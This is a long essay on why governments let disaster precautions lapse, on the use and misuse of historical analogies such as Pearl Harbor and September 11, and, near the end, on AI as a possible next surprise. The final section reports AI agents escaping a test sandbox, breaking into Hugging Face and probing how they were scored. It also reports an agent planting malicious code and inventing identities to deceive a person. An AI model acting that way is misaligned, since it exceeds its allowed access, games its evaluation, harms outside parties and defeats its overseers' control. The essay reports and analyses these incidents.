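Elections also give governments little reason to spend more on prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in each county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. By this estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, but relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, and spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no measurable support.

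Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar spent saved about $7.37 within that cycle, and about $15 when they counted later years and allowed for interest and wear.

Writers on disaster policy often repeat the figure of $15 for every dollar spent, but it is imprecise. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and additional projects may be worth less.

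*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Survey respondents may say what sounds prudent, so the paper also examines ballot measures on disaster prevention, which were as likely to pass as other measures.

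The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Reporters cover the relief that follows a disaster, but few people learn that an engineer has strengthened a levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research consistent with this, which found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. Even if voters want prevention, it wins politicians no votes when it goes unnoticed. From 1985 to 2010, only 3 percent of federal disaster spending went to preparedness.

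### Bridges

Engineering may show the same decline, even though engineers work with written standards and study past failures. In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had just written a doctoral thesis on structural failures, and his adviser, Alastair Walker, pointed out that major bridges had collapsed about every 30 years. Discover lists the cases as the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and Melbourne's West Gate in 1970.

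In their explanation, the first engineers to build a new type of bridge know its dangers and leave a wide margin of safety. When those bridges stand, later engineers build longer and more slender ones, until they meet a danger that the old margin had covered. At Tacoma Narrows the danger was wind, which had wrecked several suspension bridges a century earlier. Thirty years is roughly how long it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006) gives a similar example from shipbuilding. In the Second World War, welded Liberty ships broke up in conditions that would not have threatened earlier riveted ships.

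The engineer Henry Petroski, who made the pattern widely known, used it to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. None did, and American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) instead presented footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed alarmingly under crowds when it opened in 2000, but it did not fall. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the collapse "might still be in the range." But that bridge was forty years old, and investigators blamed undersized steel plates in its original design, a flaw that has little to do with pushing a new type of bridge too far.

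The 30-year pattern does not predict much if it can be stretched to include a different kind of bridge, a different kind of failure and a delay of seven years. The original list was also selective, leaving out the railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland, which collapsed under a train in 1891, and the second collapse at Quebec in 1916. The idea that success leads to smaller safety margins is much more convincing than the 30-year interval.

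### Attention, money and staff

A long run without accidents can make any precaution look unnecessary, including one that is preventing them. Such a precaution can be hard to defend against cuts, because its supporters have to set a disaster that did not happen against a definite saving.

Political attention also fades on its own. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and many people believe a determined effort will solve the problem. Enthusiasm cools as they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. People become discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces the first. Downs thought this happened mainly with problems that hurt a minority, since most people have no daily reminder of them. But he thought the agencies and programs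 created during the initial enthusiasm often survive and continue to have some effect.

A *focusing event* is a sudden harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that such events do not lead to better policy by themselves. In the United States, an organized community of scientists and engineers could bring proposals to Congress after each earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress concentrated more on relief. If attention lasts only a year or two, it helps to have a plan ready before the event.

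Approving a plan also does not guarantee that it will be completed on time. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen again, according to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague's account of the flood study. Congress approved a new system of levees and floodwalls that year, but it was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

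Spending more to prepare for one danger often means spending less on another. Federal spending to prepare for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the shift toward terrorism after September 11. Including grants to fire departments, most of which were for terrorism, the total rose to $3.55. Whether the country became better or worse prepared therefore depends on the danger.

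Staff turnover weakens preparedness more slowly. When experienced officials leave, their successors may not know why an odd-looking rule exists and see only the inconvenience. The House committee worries that as intelligence agencies cut staff and move others to work on China and Russia, they may lose people who understand countries that seem unimportant now, as Afghanistan did before 2001.

### Pandemic preparedness

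American preparations for pandemics have risen and fallen twice since 2001. After September 11 and the anthrax letters that autumn, Congress gave states large grants to prepare for health emergencies. The main grant program shrank from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation, and funding for a companion hospital program fell by nearly half. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile and did not replace most of them. That pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, which probably made replacing the masks seem less urgent. Hospitals ran short of N95s in the spring of 2020.

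COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never provided anything close to that. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, then let parts of the main preparedness law lapse in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration left the new office largely without staff, and the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States are based on mRNA technology.

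Intelligence agencies also pulled back. During the pandemic, Congress told the National Counterproliferation Center, which dealt with weapons of mass destruction, to watch for foreign diseases too. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sharply cut the center and moved its functions elsewhere. It argued that another office already monitored weapons proliferation and that global health lay "well outside of ODNI's core mission." A year later, the House Intelligence Committee accepted that the center might have been redundant, but it called biological threats a "terrifying and enduring danger" and wanted the agencies to remain ready to collect intelligence on them.

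Forgetting cannot explain much of this decline, since almost every adult remembers the pandemic. It is also not clear that the public wanted less preparation. In a 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, majorities even of Trump voters and people who distrusted the government said it should have spent more beforehand to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

A better explanation is that the pandemic left Americans bitterly divided over vaccines, school closures and the health agencies. Pearl Harbor and September 11 at first increased support for the institutions that had failed to prevent them, whereas COVID-19 reduced trust in the institutions that would have to prepare for the next pandemic. Remembering COVID-19 vividly could therefore make some people less willing to fund those institutions.

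### The reforms after September 11

The 9/11 Commission made 41 recommendations. The House committee's 2026 review covers those on intelligence, along with several on screening travelers, and groups them under nine headings:

| Recommendation | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Create a National Counterterrorism Center | Adopted in 2004 |
| Create a national intelligence director | Adopted in 2004 |
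| Publish the total intelligence budget | Adopted from 2007 |
| Keep domestic intelligence in the FBI | Adopted |
| Create a center on weapons of mass destruction | Adopted in 2004, cut back in 2025 |
| Strengthen oversight by Congress | Partly adopted |
| Share information between agencies | In progress |
| Screen travelers, with biometric checks on entry and exit | In progress |
| Move CIA paramilitary operations to the Pentagon | Not adopted |

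The committee thinks the adopted reforms have largely achieved their main aim of helping to prevent another attack on that scale. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the committee on May 20, 2026, that this was "a towering achievement." The committee says luck, alert citizens and foreign police also helped.

Hoffman was more critical of the institutions. He recalled that the Commission's chairmen had in 2011 called the intelligence director's power over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous," and he said such concerns had "arguably not abated." He also called it "a dangerous anachronism" that the law bars the National Counterterrorism Center from acting against domestic terrorism. The reforms created these faults or left them in place, so the faults are not evidence that the reforms have decayed.

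Some reforms were never finished. Congress first tried to set up an automated system for recording foreigners' arrivals and departures in 1996, five years before the attacks. By 2026 the government was checking fingerprints or faces at most points of entry, but it had not completed a biometric exit system for any kind of crossing. Congress also never merged its two intelligence committees or gave them control of intelligence funding, as the Commission had proposed. As a compromise, the House created a panel in 2007 with members from both the intelligence and appropriations committees, but disbanded it four years later. Members still guard their committees' powers closely, even after the attacks.

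Information sharing is the clearest case of possible decline. It has improved greatly since the CIA kept information about Mihdhar's visa from the FBI. But the House committee reports that agencies have recently published more of their analysis in forms that only their own leaders can see, and that some have added restrictions on access during disputes over jurisdiction. If this continues, it will bring back one of the most important faults of 2001. The committee gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how far this has gone.

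The surveillance authority that expired is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the committee, more than 60 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief draw at least partly on it. Congress created the program in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. That authorization ran out in 2026, but the court that supervises the program had already approved it until mid-March 2027.

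This lapse was partly by design, because Congress had set an expiry date to make itself debate the program again. Members of both parties were also worried about the FBI's failures to follow the rules. Someone who thinks the program threatens Americans' privacy could see the lapse as the system working as intended. The committee supports renewal and wants longer terms. The weakness of an expiry date is that the program ends if Congress fails to agree, even if Congress never decided to end it.

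### When a decline makes sense

A government that never dropped a precaution would spend its budget guarding against past disasters. Al-Qaeda is weaker than it was in 2001, and China is a stronger rival. The House committee argues that two decades of concentrating on terrorism left too few resources for catching foreign spies, and it calls the country's defenses against spying "eerily similar" to its defenses against terrorism before September 11. On that view, moving money and people away from counterterrorism is overdue.

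The threshold rule for warnings, applied to precautions in general, helps distinguish a sensible cut from a lapse. If the danger, the possible loss and the cost of a precaution have not changed, dropping the precaution needs some other justification. Gallagher's insurance study is useful because the risk of flooding and the price of a policy stayed nearly constant, yet owners still dropped their policies. The Czech villagers are harder to judge because the benefits of living near water may have grown.

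When spending falls is another clue to whether it follows danger or attention. Danger subsides at different times in different cases, so spending that falls on much the same schedule after every disaster is probably following attention.

Another way to tell a reallocation from a lapse is to check whether anyone made a decision. Officials who reallocate resources can usually say what they cut, why, and where the money went. Often nobody decides on a lapse, as when masks expire or an expert retires without a successor. ODNI published its reasons for cutting the biosecurity work, but to show that this was a reallocation, it would also have to show that another office has the staff and time to do that work.

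A quiet period is weak evidence for or against keeping precautions in place. Failed attempts, near misses and unannounced tests are stronger evidence. Officials should also consider how quickly they could reverse a cut. They can restart patrols within days, but training analysts in a language and a region takes years.

### Precautions that outlast memory

The simplest way to preserve a precaution is to make it continue unless someone decides to stop it. Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that homeowners keep the policies they buy just after a flood. This would probably help most of them. But the flood insurance program charges most homeowners 30 to 40 percent more than their expected losses, and some may buy too much insurance because a flood has alarmed them, so a few would be locked into a bad purchase.

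Building codes also keep protecting people after they forget a disaster, because a house built to withstand a hurricane stays strong. Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in Florida in 1992, and ten years later a statewide code replaced varying local rules. In a 2018 study of insurance losses, Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done found that the new code had reduced wind damage by as much as 72 percent. However, codes mostly protect new buildings, and legislators can weaken them. Hurricane Michael hit Florida's northwestern coast in 2018, and until 2007 the state had exempted much of that coast from the rules on protecting windows against flying debris.

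A standing agency keeps a budget and a staff in place, as Downs expected, but its work can drift from its original purpose. The 9/11 Commission imagined an intelligence director with a few hundred staff, but the office grew far larger, and in 2025 its own leaders called it bloated and distracted by tasks outside its mandate. Israel's experience in 2023 shows that an intelligence service can also survive with its old faults. The House committee suggests reviving an idea that Congress authorized in 2004, a reserve of former intelligence officers whom the agencies could call back in an emergency. That would preserve some expertise for less money than keeping everyone on the payroll.

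Hundreds of old stone markers along Japan's northeastern coast show how far past tsunamis reached or where to flee. The best known, in the hamlet of Aneyoshi, was put up after the 1933 tsunami and warns residents not to build homes below it. They obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped about 100 meters short of the stone.

Aneyoshi is famous because the stone worked there. Other villages on the same coast moved uphill after a tsunami in 1896, drifted back toward their boats, and lost many people in 1933. Still, the stone has an advantage over most memorials because it marks the exact line to build above. Fanta and colleagues suspect that Czech villagers knew they should build higher but did not know how high.

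Regular drills can make responding to a warning habitual. Schools in the Japanese city of Kamaishi had taught children for several years to run for high ground without waiting for instructions. The 2011 tsunami killed about 1,000 people there, but all except five of the city's roughly 2,900 schoolchildren survived. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the drills, because most of the children were at school with their teachers, while many of the dead were elderly. At Okawa Elementary School, farther south, teachers kept the children in the playground for most of the 50 minutes before the wave arrived, although there was a hill behind the school, and 74 children died. The school had an emergency manual, but its only evacuation sites for a tsunami were an unspecified vacant lot or park.

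## When a past catastrophe is a good guide to a new danger

The stone at Aneyoshi worked in 2011 because the new tsunami struck the same coast as the old one. People who cite Pearl Harbor or September 11 as a warning are usually worried about something quite different. They are using a *historical analogy*, an inference that because two events share some features, they probably share another. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, give the usual form of the argument:

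1. In the past, situation X led to outcome Y.
2. Today's situation resembles X.
3. Today's situation will therefore lead to something like Y.

In July 1950, President Harry Truman told Congress that giving in to aggression in the 1930s had led to war and that the United States should therefore defend South Korea. Such an argument depends on a causal claim about the past, so the new case has to resemble the old one in whatever caused the outcome. Japan and al-Qaeda both attacked in the morning, but that similarity doesn't help in deciding how to fight either of them.

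People use historical analogies for at least four purposes:

| Purpose | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why did this happen? | In 2001, as in 1941, officials were looking for an attack overseas |
| Predict | What will happen next? | More attacks will follow, as they did after Pearl Harbor |
| Prescribe | What should we do? | Go to war and fight until the enemy surrenders |
| Persuade | Why should others agree? | A president reminds the public of "infamy" |

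The same comparison can be good for one purpose and bad for another.

### How leaders use the past

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that leaders learn too much from a few vivid events, especially ones that they lived through as young adults or that greatly affected their country. They remember what happened better than why. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) similarly argues that people rely on one formative experience and the most recent case that seems similar to the present one, a very small sample. The Michigan surveys of public memory fit this account, since Americans mostly named events from their youth.

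Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) describes six ways leaders use analogies. They use them to define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a possible response, and then to assess whether that response will work, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

Khong tested this on the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers often mentioned Munich, the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. But Khong concluded from official records and interviews that the Korean War influenced them more. The United States had saved South Korea, but China had entered the war when American troops advanced far into the North. Remembering Korea would lead officials to intervene in Vietnam gradually, as Johnson did, while Munich alone would not explain his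 restraint.

Leaders can also choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterward, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out. Khong's evidence partly counters this objection, because officials also cited Korea in private, where they had less need to win support for the policy. Still, officials could have feared China without any analogy.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued in October 1964 that South Vietnam's situation differed from South Korea's. South Korea had had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a shaky government and faced slow infiltration. Ball failed to persuade Johnson.

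In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended a more systematic version of Ball's exercise. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes its main steps. Before discussing what to do, officials sort their beliefs into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone mentions a past case, they list how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May thought that if they could not find at least three likenesses and three differences, they needed to discuss the comparison further.

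Neustadt and May's best example of leaders using history well involved Pearl Harbor. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers considered a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some objected that the United States would be doing what Japan did in 1941. According to Donato, this moral comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to strike at once. The advisers dropped less useful comparisons with the Berlin blockade and the Suez crisis.

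The comparison between attacking Cuba and Pearl Harbor was sound because it relied only on a feature that the two cases shared, a surprise attack in peacetime. But a good outcome is weak evidence of good reasoning. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, had also impressed Kennedy. E-International Relations argues that Tuchman's explanation of the war was wrong but probably made Kennedy more cautious.

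### Experiments on analogies

Irrelevant similarities to a past event can affect how people respond to a new one. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. In one version, details recalled the Second World War: refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, although these details had no bearing on what would work.

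Gilovich found something similar among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played the same position. All these samples were small.

Ghilani and colleagues ran four larger experiments, with 1,282 people in all, to test whether different lessons from the past changed predictions about current events. In one, participants read about the American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some read that the strikes had helped cause September 11, and others that they had prevented an even worse attack. The first group was more pessimistic about an Italian military intervention against ISIS.

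In another experiment, participants read about Kosovo's 1991 independence referendum and then predicted what would happen after Catalonia's in 2017. It made no difference whether they read that the Kosovo vote had been a major or a minor cause of the war there. Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the effect was 0.24. If this pattern is real, analogies matter most early in a crisis, when few people know much about it.

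Analogies can be more effective when a leader uses them openly. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) showed 4,444 Americans several foreign policy scenarios. Agreement that the president's decision was the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when the president justified it with a historical analogy. But the published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reports that analogies persuaded people no better than other reasoned justifications, such as citing experts.

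Appeals to Pearl Harbor and September 11 failed to persuade Americans in at least one test. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, recalled both attacks when he asked Congress for help in March 2022. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) used excerpts from the speech in survey experiments and found that they stirred Americans' emotions but did not increase their support for aid. The results may differ from Blair's because Zelensky was a foreign leader asking for help, or because approving of a president's strategy commits respondents to nothing.

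E-International Relations suggests that lessons are most likely to catch on when they are simple, name a single cause and call for action. That would help explain the appeal of Pearl Harbor as an analogy, since "be ready next time" is easier to remember than a list of what the codebreakers could and could not read. It would also mean that a lesson's popularity is poor evidence that it is right.

### Pearl Harbor after September 11

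Comparing 9/11 with Pearl Harbor led Americans to expect a powerful enemy, a war and a clear victory. But the terrorism scholar Greg Barton described the attackers in Interaksyon as a "ragtag collection of rebels living in mountain hideouts." They had no fleet, no industry and no government that could surrender for them.

Some officials still looked for a state behind the 9/11 attacks. Dower quotes Richard Clarke's account of September 12, when Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that the operation was too sophisticated for a terrorist group without a state sponsor and that Iraq must have helped. President Bush asked Clarke the same day to find out whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, was involved. Five months earlier, Wolfowitz had dismissed bin Laden as "this little terrorist in Afghanistan." Clarke had spent years trying to interest officials in al-Qaeda, and he faulted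 them for showing the same disbelief after the attacks as before.

The expectation of a war against a state was partly right. Afghanistan's Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda, and American forces overthrew it within months. But al-Qaeda's leaders, unlike Japan's, could escape across a border.

The comparison was most misleading about victory. When Japan surrendered aboard the battleship *Missouri* in September 1945, the ship flew the flag that had flown over the Capitol on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack. On May 1, 2003, Bush stood on an aircraft carrier under a banner reading "Mission Accomplished" and announced the end of major combat in Iraq, but the fighting went on for years.

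Before the invasion of Iraq, Bush had also cited Japan and Germany as evidence that a defeated enemy could become a democracy. The historian who wrote the best-known account of the occupation of Japan disagreed in *Boston Review* in early 2003. He warned that Iraq was unlikely to offer any of the advantages the occupiers had in Japan: a formal surrender, an emperor who supported them and a civil service that kept working.

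Dower finds a better parallel between Japan's leaders in 1941 and America's in 2003. Both started a war of choice and called it a necessity, and both relied on optimistic assumptions, including about how the other side would react. Japan's leaders assumed, among other things, that Germany would win in Europe and that Americans would be reluctant to fight a long war. Neither government seriously reconsidered its aims. On this reading, Americans in 2003 could have learned more from Pearl Harbor by comparing themselves with the attackers, as Kennedy's advisers had done in 1962.

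It is harder to show that the Pearl Harbor analogy helped cause the Iraq war. Some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s, and Dower thinks their immediate suspicion of Iraq after 9/11 was probably both sincere and calculated. Advocates of the war also compared Saddam with Hitler, so the Munich analogy may have mattered more. The Pearl Harbor analogy probably contributed more to public anger and hopes for a decisive victory than to the choice of Iraq.

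The comparison worked best as a guide to Americans' own behavior. After each attack, they went from underestimating the enemy to imagining it could do almost anything. In March 1942, *The New York Times Magazine* ran an article titled "Japanese Superman? That, Too, Is a Fallacy." In 2004, the 9/11 Commission warned that Americans were being shown an "omnipotent, unslayable hydra." Japan and al-Qaeda had little in common, but the reactions came from the same country, with some of the same institutions and habits.

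### The cyber Pearl Harbor

Since 1991, Americans have used Pearl Harbor to warn about attacks on computers. That June, the security writer Winn Schwartau told a House subcommittee that government and commercial computers were so poorly protected that they were an "electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen." In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He imagined attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country.

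Many officials and companies have acted out such scenarios. *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026) traces them to exercises that RAND ran in the 1990s. In one published in 1996, Iran used devastating cyberattacks against its neighbors and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. By October 2026 the United States was in fact at war with Iran, and Lawson judged that cyberattacks had been the least effective part of Iran's response. One war cannot settle the question, but few predictions of this kind have been tested so directly.

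No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of Pearl Harbor, though some have resembled it in part. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In February 2022, about an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian military used. The modem attack was a surprise attack at the start of a war, but it did not cripple Ukraine's defense.

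Computer attacks have nevertheless done enormous damage. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cites an estimate that worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars between 1999 and 2004. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly four times what the New York Fed's economists estimated the city lost because of September 11. Healey worked at an investment bank that disconnected itself from the internet for a week in January 2003 because of a worm called SQL Slammer. Slammer reached nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. It flooded networks with traffic but did not destroy any files.

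These losses do not fit the image well. They came from a series of incidents rather than one large attack, and most of the worms were not the work of enemy governments. The worms that Healey fought all exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. Later, criminals learned to encrypt victims' files and demand payment, while intelligence agencies quietly stole secrets. Someone who prepared only for a sudden enemy strike would have missed much of this.

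In 1991, the same year as Schwartau's testimony, a report called *Computers at Risk* gave a less memorable but more accurate warning than the Pearl Harbor analogy. It described patient, well-funded attackers who would exploit a successful intrusion for as long as possible. Healey considers this an early description of what security experts now call advanced persistent threats.

People who issued the dramatic warnings can reply that the warnings prompted the defenses that prevented a catastrophe, and there is some evidence for this. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team broke into Pentagon networks using publicly available tools. The exercise and real intrusions the following year led the military to create a command to defend its networks.

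But actual attacks seem to have prompted more of the improvement. In 2000, a teenager's attacks on Amazon, eBay and other websites led to the first White House summit on cybersecurity. After several damaging worms, customers and officials pressed Microsoft to make its products safer. The company took 8,500 employees off developing new Windows features and spent two months retraining staff to write secure software. Healey also attributes improvements in network defense to Chinese spying. Warnings may have made people readier to respond to these incidents, but the record does not show that the image of Pearl Harbor was necessary.

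The fact that no cyber Pearl Harbor has happened so far does not show that one is impossible. Someone could have made the same argument about a second Pearl Harbor at any time in the sixty years before September 11.

### Preparing for the last surprise

Forgetting a catastrophe is dangerous, but so is preparing too narrowly for a repeat of it. In *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise* (O'Neill, 2026), a retired official from the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center argues that governments fix the weaknesses they now understand while the next enemy looks for others. The US national security system built after Pearl Harbor was designed mainly to deal with the Soviet Union and its missiles. NORAD was still watching for threats from abroad when the 9/11 hijackers took off from American airports.

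O'Neill also cites the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, but Israeli analysts seem to have repeated an old mistake about their enemy's intentions rather than prepared too narrowly for another attack like the last one.

France's Maginot Line is a better example. According to E-International Relations, the line's builders had understood the First World War correctly. On the Western Front, attacks on well-defended positions had usually gained little ground and led to enormous losses. But by 1940 Germany had learned to combine tanks, infantry and aircraft, and its main attack went around the strongest part of the line.

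A precaution against the last attack can create a new danger. After September 11, airlines installed stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, because hijackers have less reason to try if they know they cannot get into a cockpit.

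A government should therefore block the path the last attackers used, especially if it can do so cheaply, but should not treat that as preparation for surprise in general. O'Neill wants young officials to question the assumptions behind the system built after 2001 as seriously as investigators questioned the system that failed in 2001.

### Five tests for a comparison

These cases suggest five questions to ask before using a past catastrophe as a guide:

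1. **Is the claim about the past correct?** Many people cite Pearl Harbor to show that agencies should pool their intelligence, but September 11 supports that lesson much better. A lesson can be useful even if it is wrong about the event that made it famous, but then the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

2. **Is the same cause at work in the new case?** Japan's surrender ended the fighting because its government controlled its forces. Al-Qaeda had no comparable government, so defeating a state could not end that conflict in the same way. Ball's comparison of Korea and Vietnam is a good model, because each difference on his list affected whether American intervention would work.

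3. **What do other cases suggest?** In 1976, after a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. The milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were also relevant, as were outbreaks that had died out. Vaccination may still have been a reasonable precaution, but 1918 alone could not show how likely a catastrophe was. Famous disasters are a biased sample, because few people remember the false alarms.

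4. **What would count against it?** Neustadt and May named a question after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked in 1976 what new evidence should change the vaccination plan. Predictions of a cyber Pearl Harbor rarely come with a date or a minimum level of damage, so their supporters can always say that it has not happened yet. RAND's scenario was more useful in this respect, because people could compare it with a real conflict with Iran.

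5. **Would the precaution help if the next attack were different?** Microsoft's security work made it harder for worms, criminals and spies to exploit its software, so it was useful whether or not anyone was planning a cyber Pearl Harbor. The Maginot Line depended much more on where and how Germany attacked. A precaution that works against several dangers can be worthwhile even if the comparison that inspired it turns out to be wrong.

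## What the comparison implies for artificial intelligence

In the months before the 25th anniversary of September 11, several people with long careers in national security warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause the next such surprise, and some of them had a recent event in mind.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment that should have had no internet access, but the agents escaped. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a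 Washington think tank, called the incident the first publicly known case of its kind.

The harm was small. The agents reached some internal data and login credentials, and Hugging Face canceled the credentials, fixed the flaws and told law enforcement. OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week later. The agents were first reported to be after the answers to the test, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked.

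CNAS and OpenAI called the break-in a *warning shot*, the AI debate's term for an incident that does limited harm but reveals a larger danger in time to act. Public reaction was muted at first. On August 7, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal."

### Who compared AI with the two attacks

Jen Easterly, who worked in counterterrorism and then led the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, made the fullest comparison. Her August essay for *The New York Times* also ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Besides the July incident, it described an agent made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and invented identities to trick a person into running it. Easterly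 likened such incidents to the Phoenix memo and the reports of al-Qaeda operatives entering the country. She wrote that the AI incidents are easy to dismiss because they did little damage.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who had advised the White House on AI, testified to the House Intelligence Committee on the day OpenAI made its disclosure. He warned that AI was advancing faster than government institutions could adapt, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). Buchanan recalled that before September 11 the government had failed to connect information scattered across its agencies. With AI, he said, "the most important data points come from outside government, in private companies."

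Philip Bobbitt, who worked on strategic planning at the National Security Council under President Clinton, wrote in *The New York Times* on September 10 that AI had made two kinds of attack predictable: a cyberattack on infrastructure such as banking and health care, and the release of a deadly pathogen by a small group or even one person. According to Lawson, Bobbitt also claimed to have predicted September 11 in a memo in the summer of 1999. The memo would be stronger evidence of his foresight if it came with a list of his other predictions, so that readers could see how often he was right.

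The House Intelligence Committee quoted Buchanan approvingly in its August review of the 9/11 Commission's work. The review's eleventh recommendation, on "black swan" risks from AI, is mainly about terrorists using AI models to build weapons of mass destruction. The label fits badly, since Congress has already described this danger in a published report and a black swan is something nobody could have expected. The committee wants officials to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists, and wants intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report* (2026) objected that this included no specific measure for preventing a disaster. The objection is fair, because nobody can check whether officials have considered something carefully the way they can check whether Congress created a director of national intelligence.

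Pearl Harbor has come up less often. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (December 2, 2026) discussed the computer failures that had hit Microsoft, several airlines, JPMorgan Chase and others in November. The likely cause was companies rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found. Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminals had caused the outages.

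Easterly wrote mostly about AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, while Bobbitt and the committee feared people who would use AI to attack, so evidence for one danger is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### The argument and its premises

The case for treating AI like the threat of 2001 usually runs roughly as follows:

1. Signals of a serious danger already exist.
2. They are scattered, and many are inside private companies.
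3. Institutions act only after serious harm.
4. The harm from AI could be too large to learn from.
5. So the government must act before it is certain of the danger.

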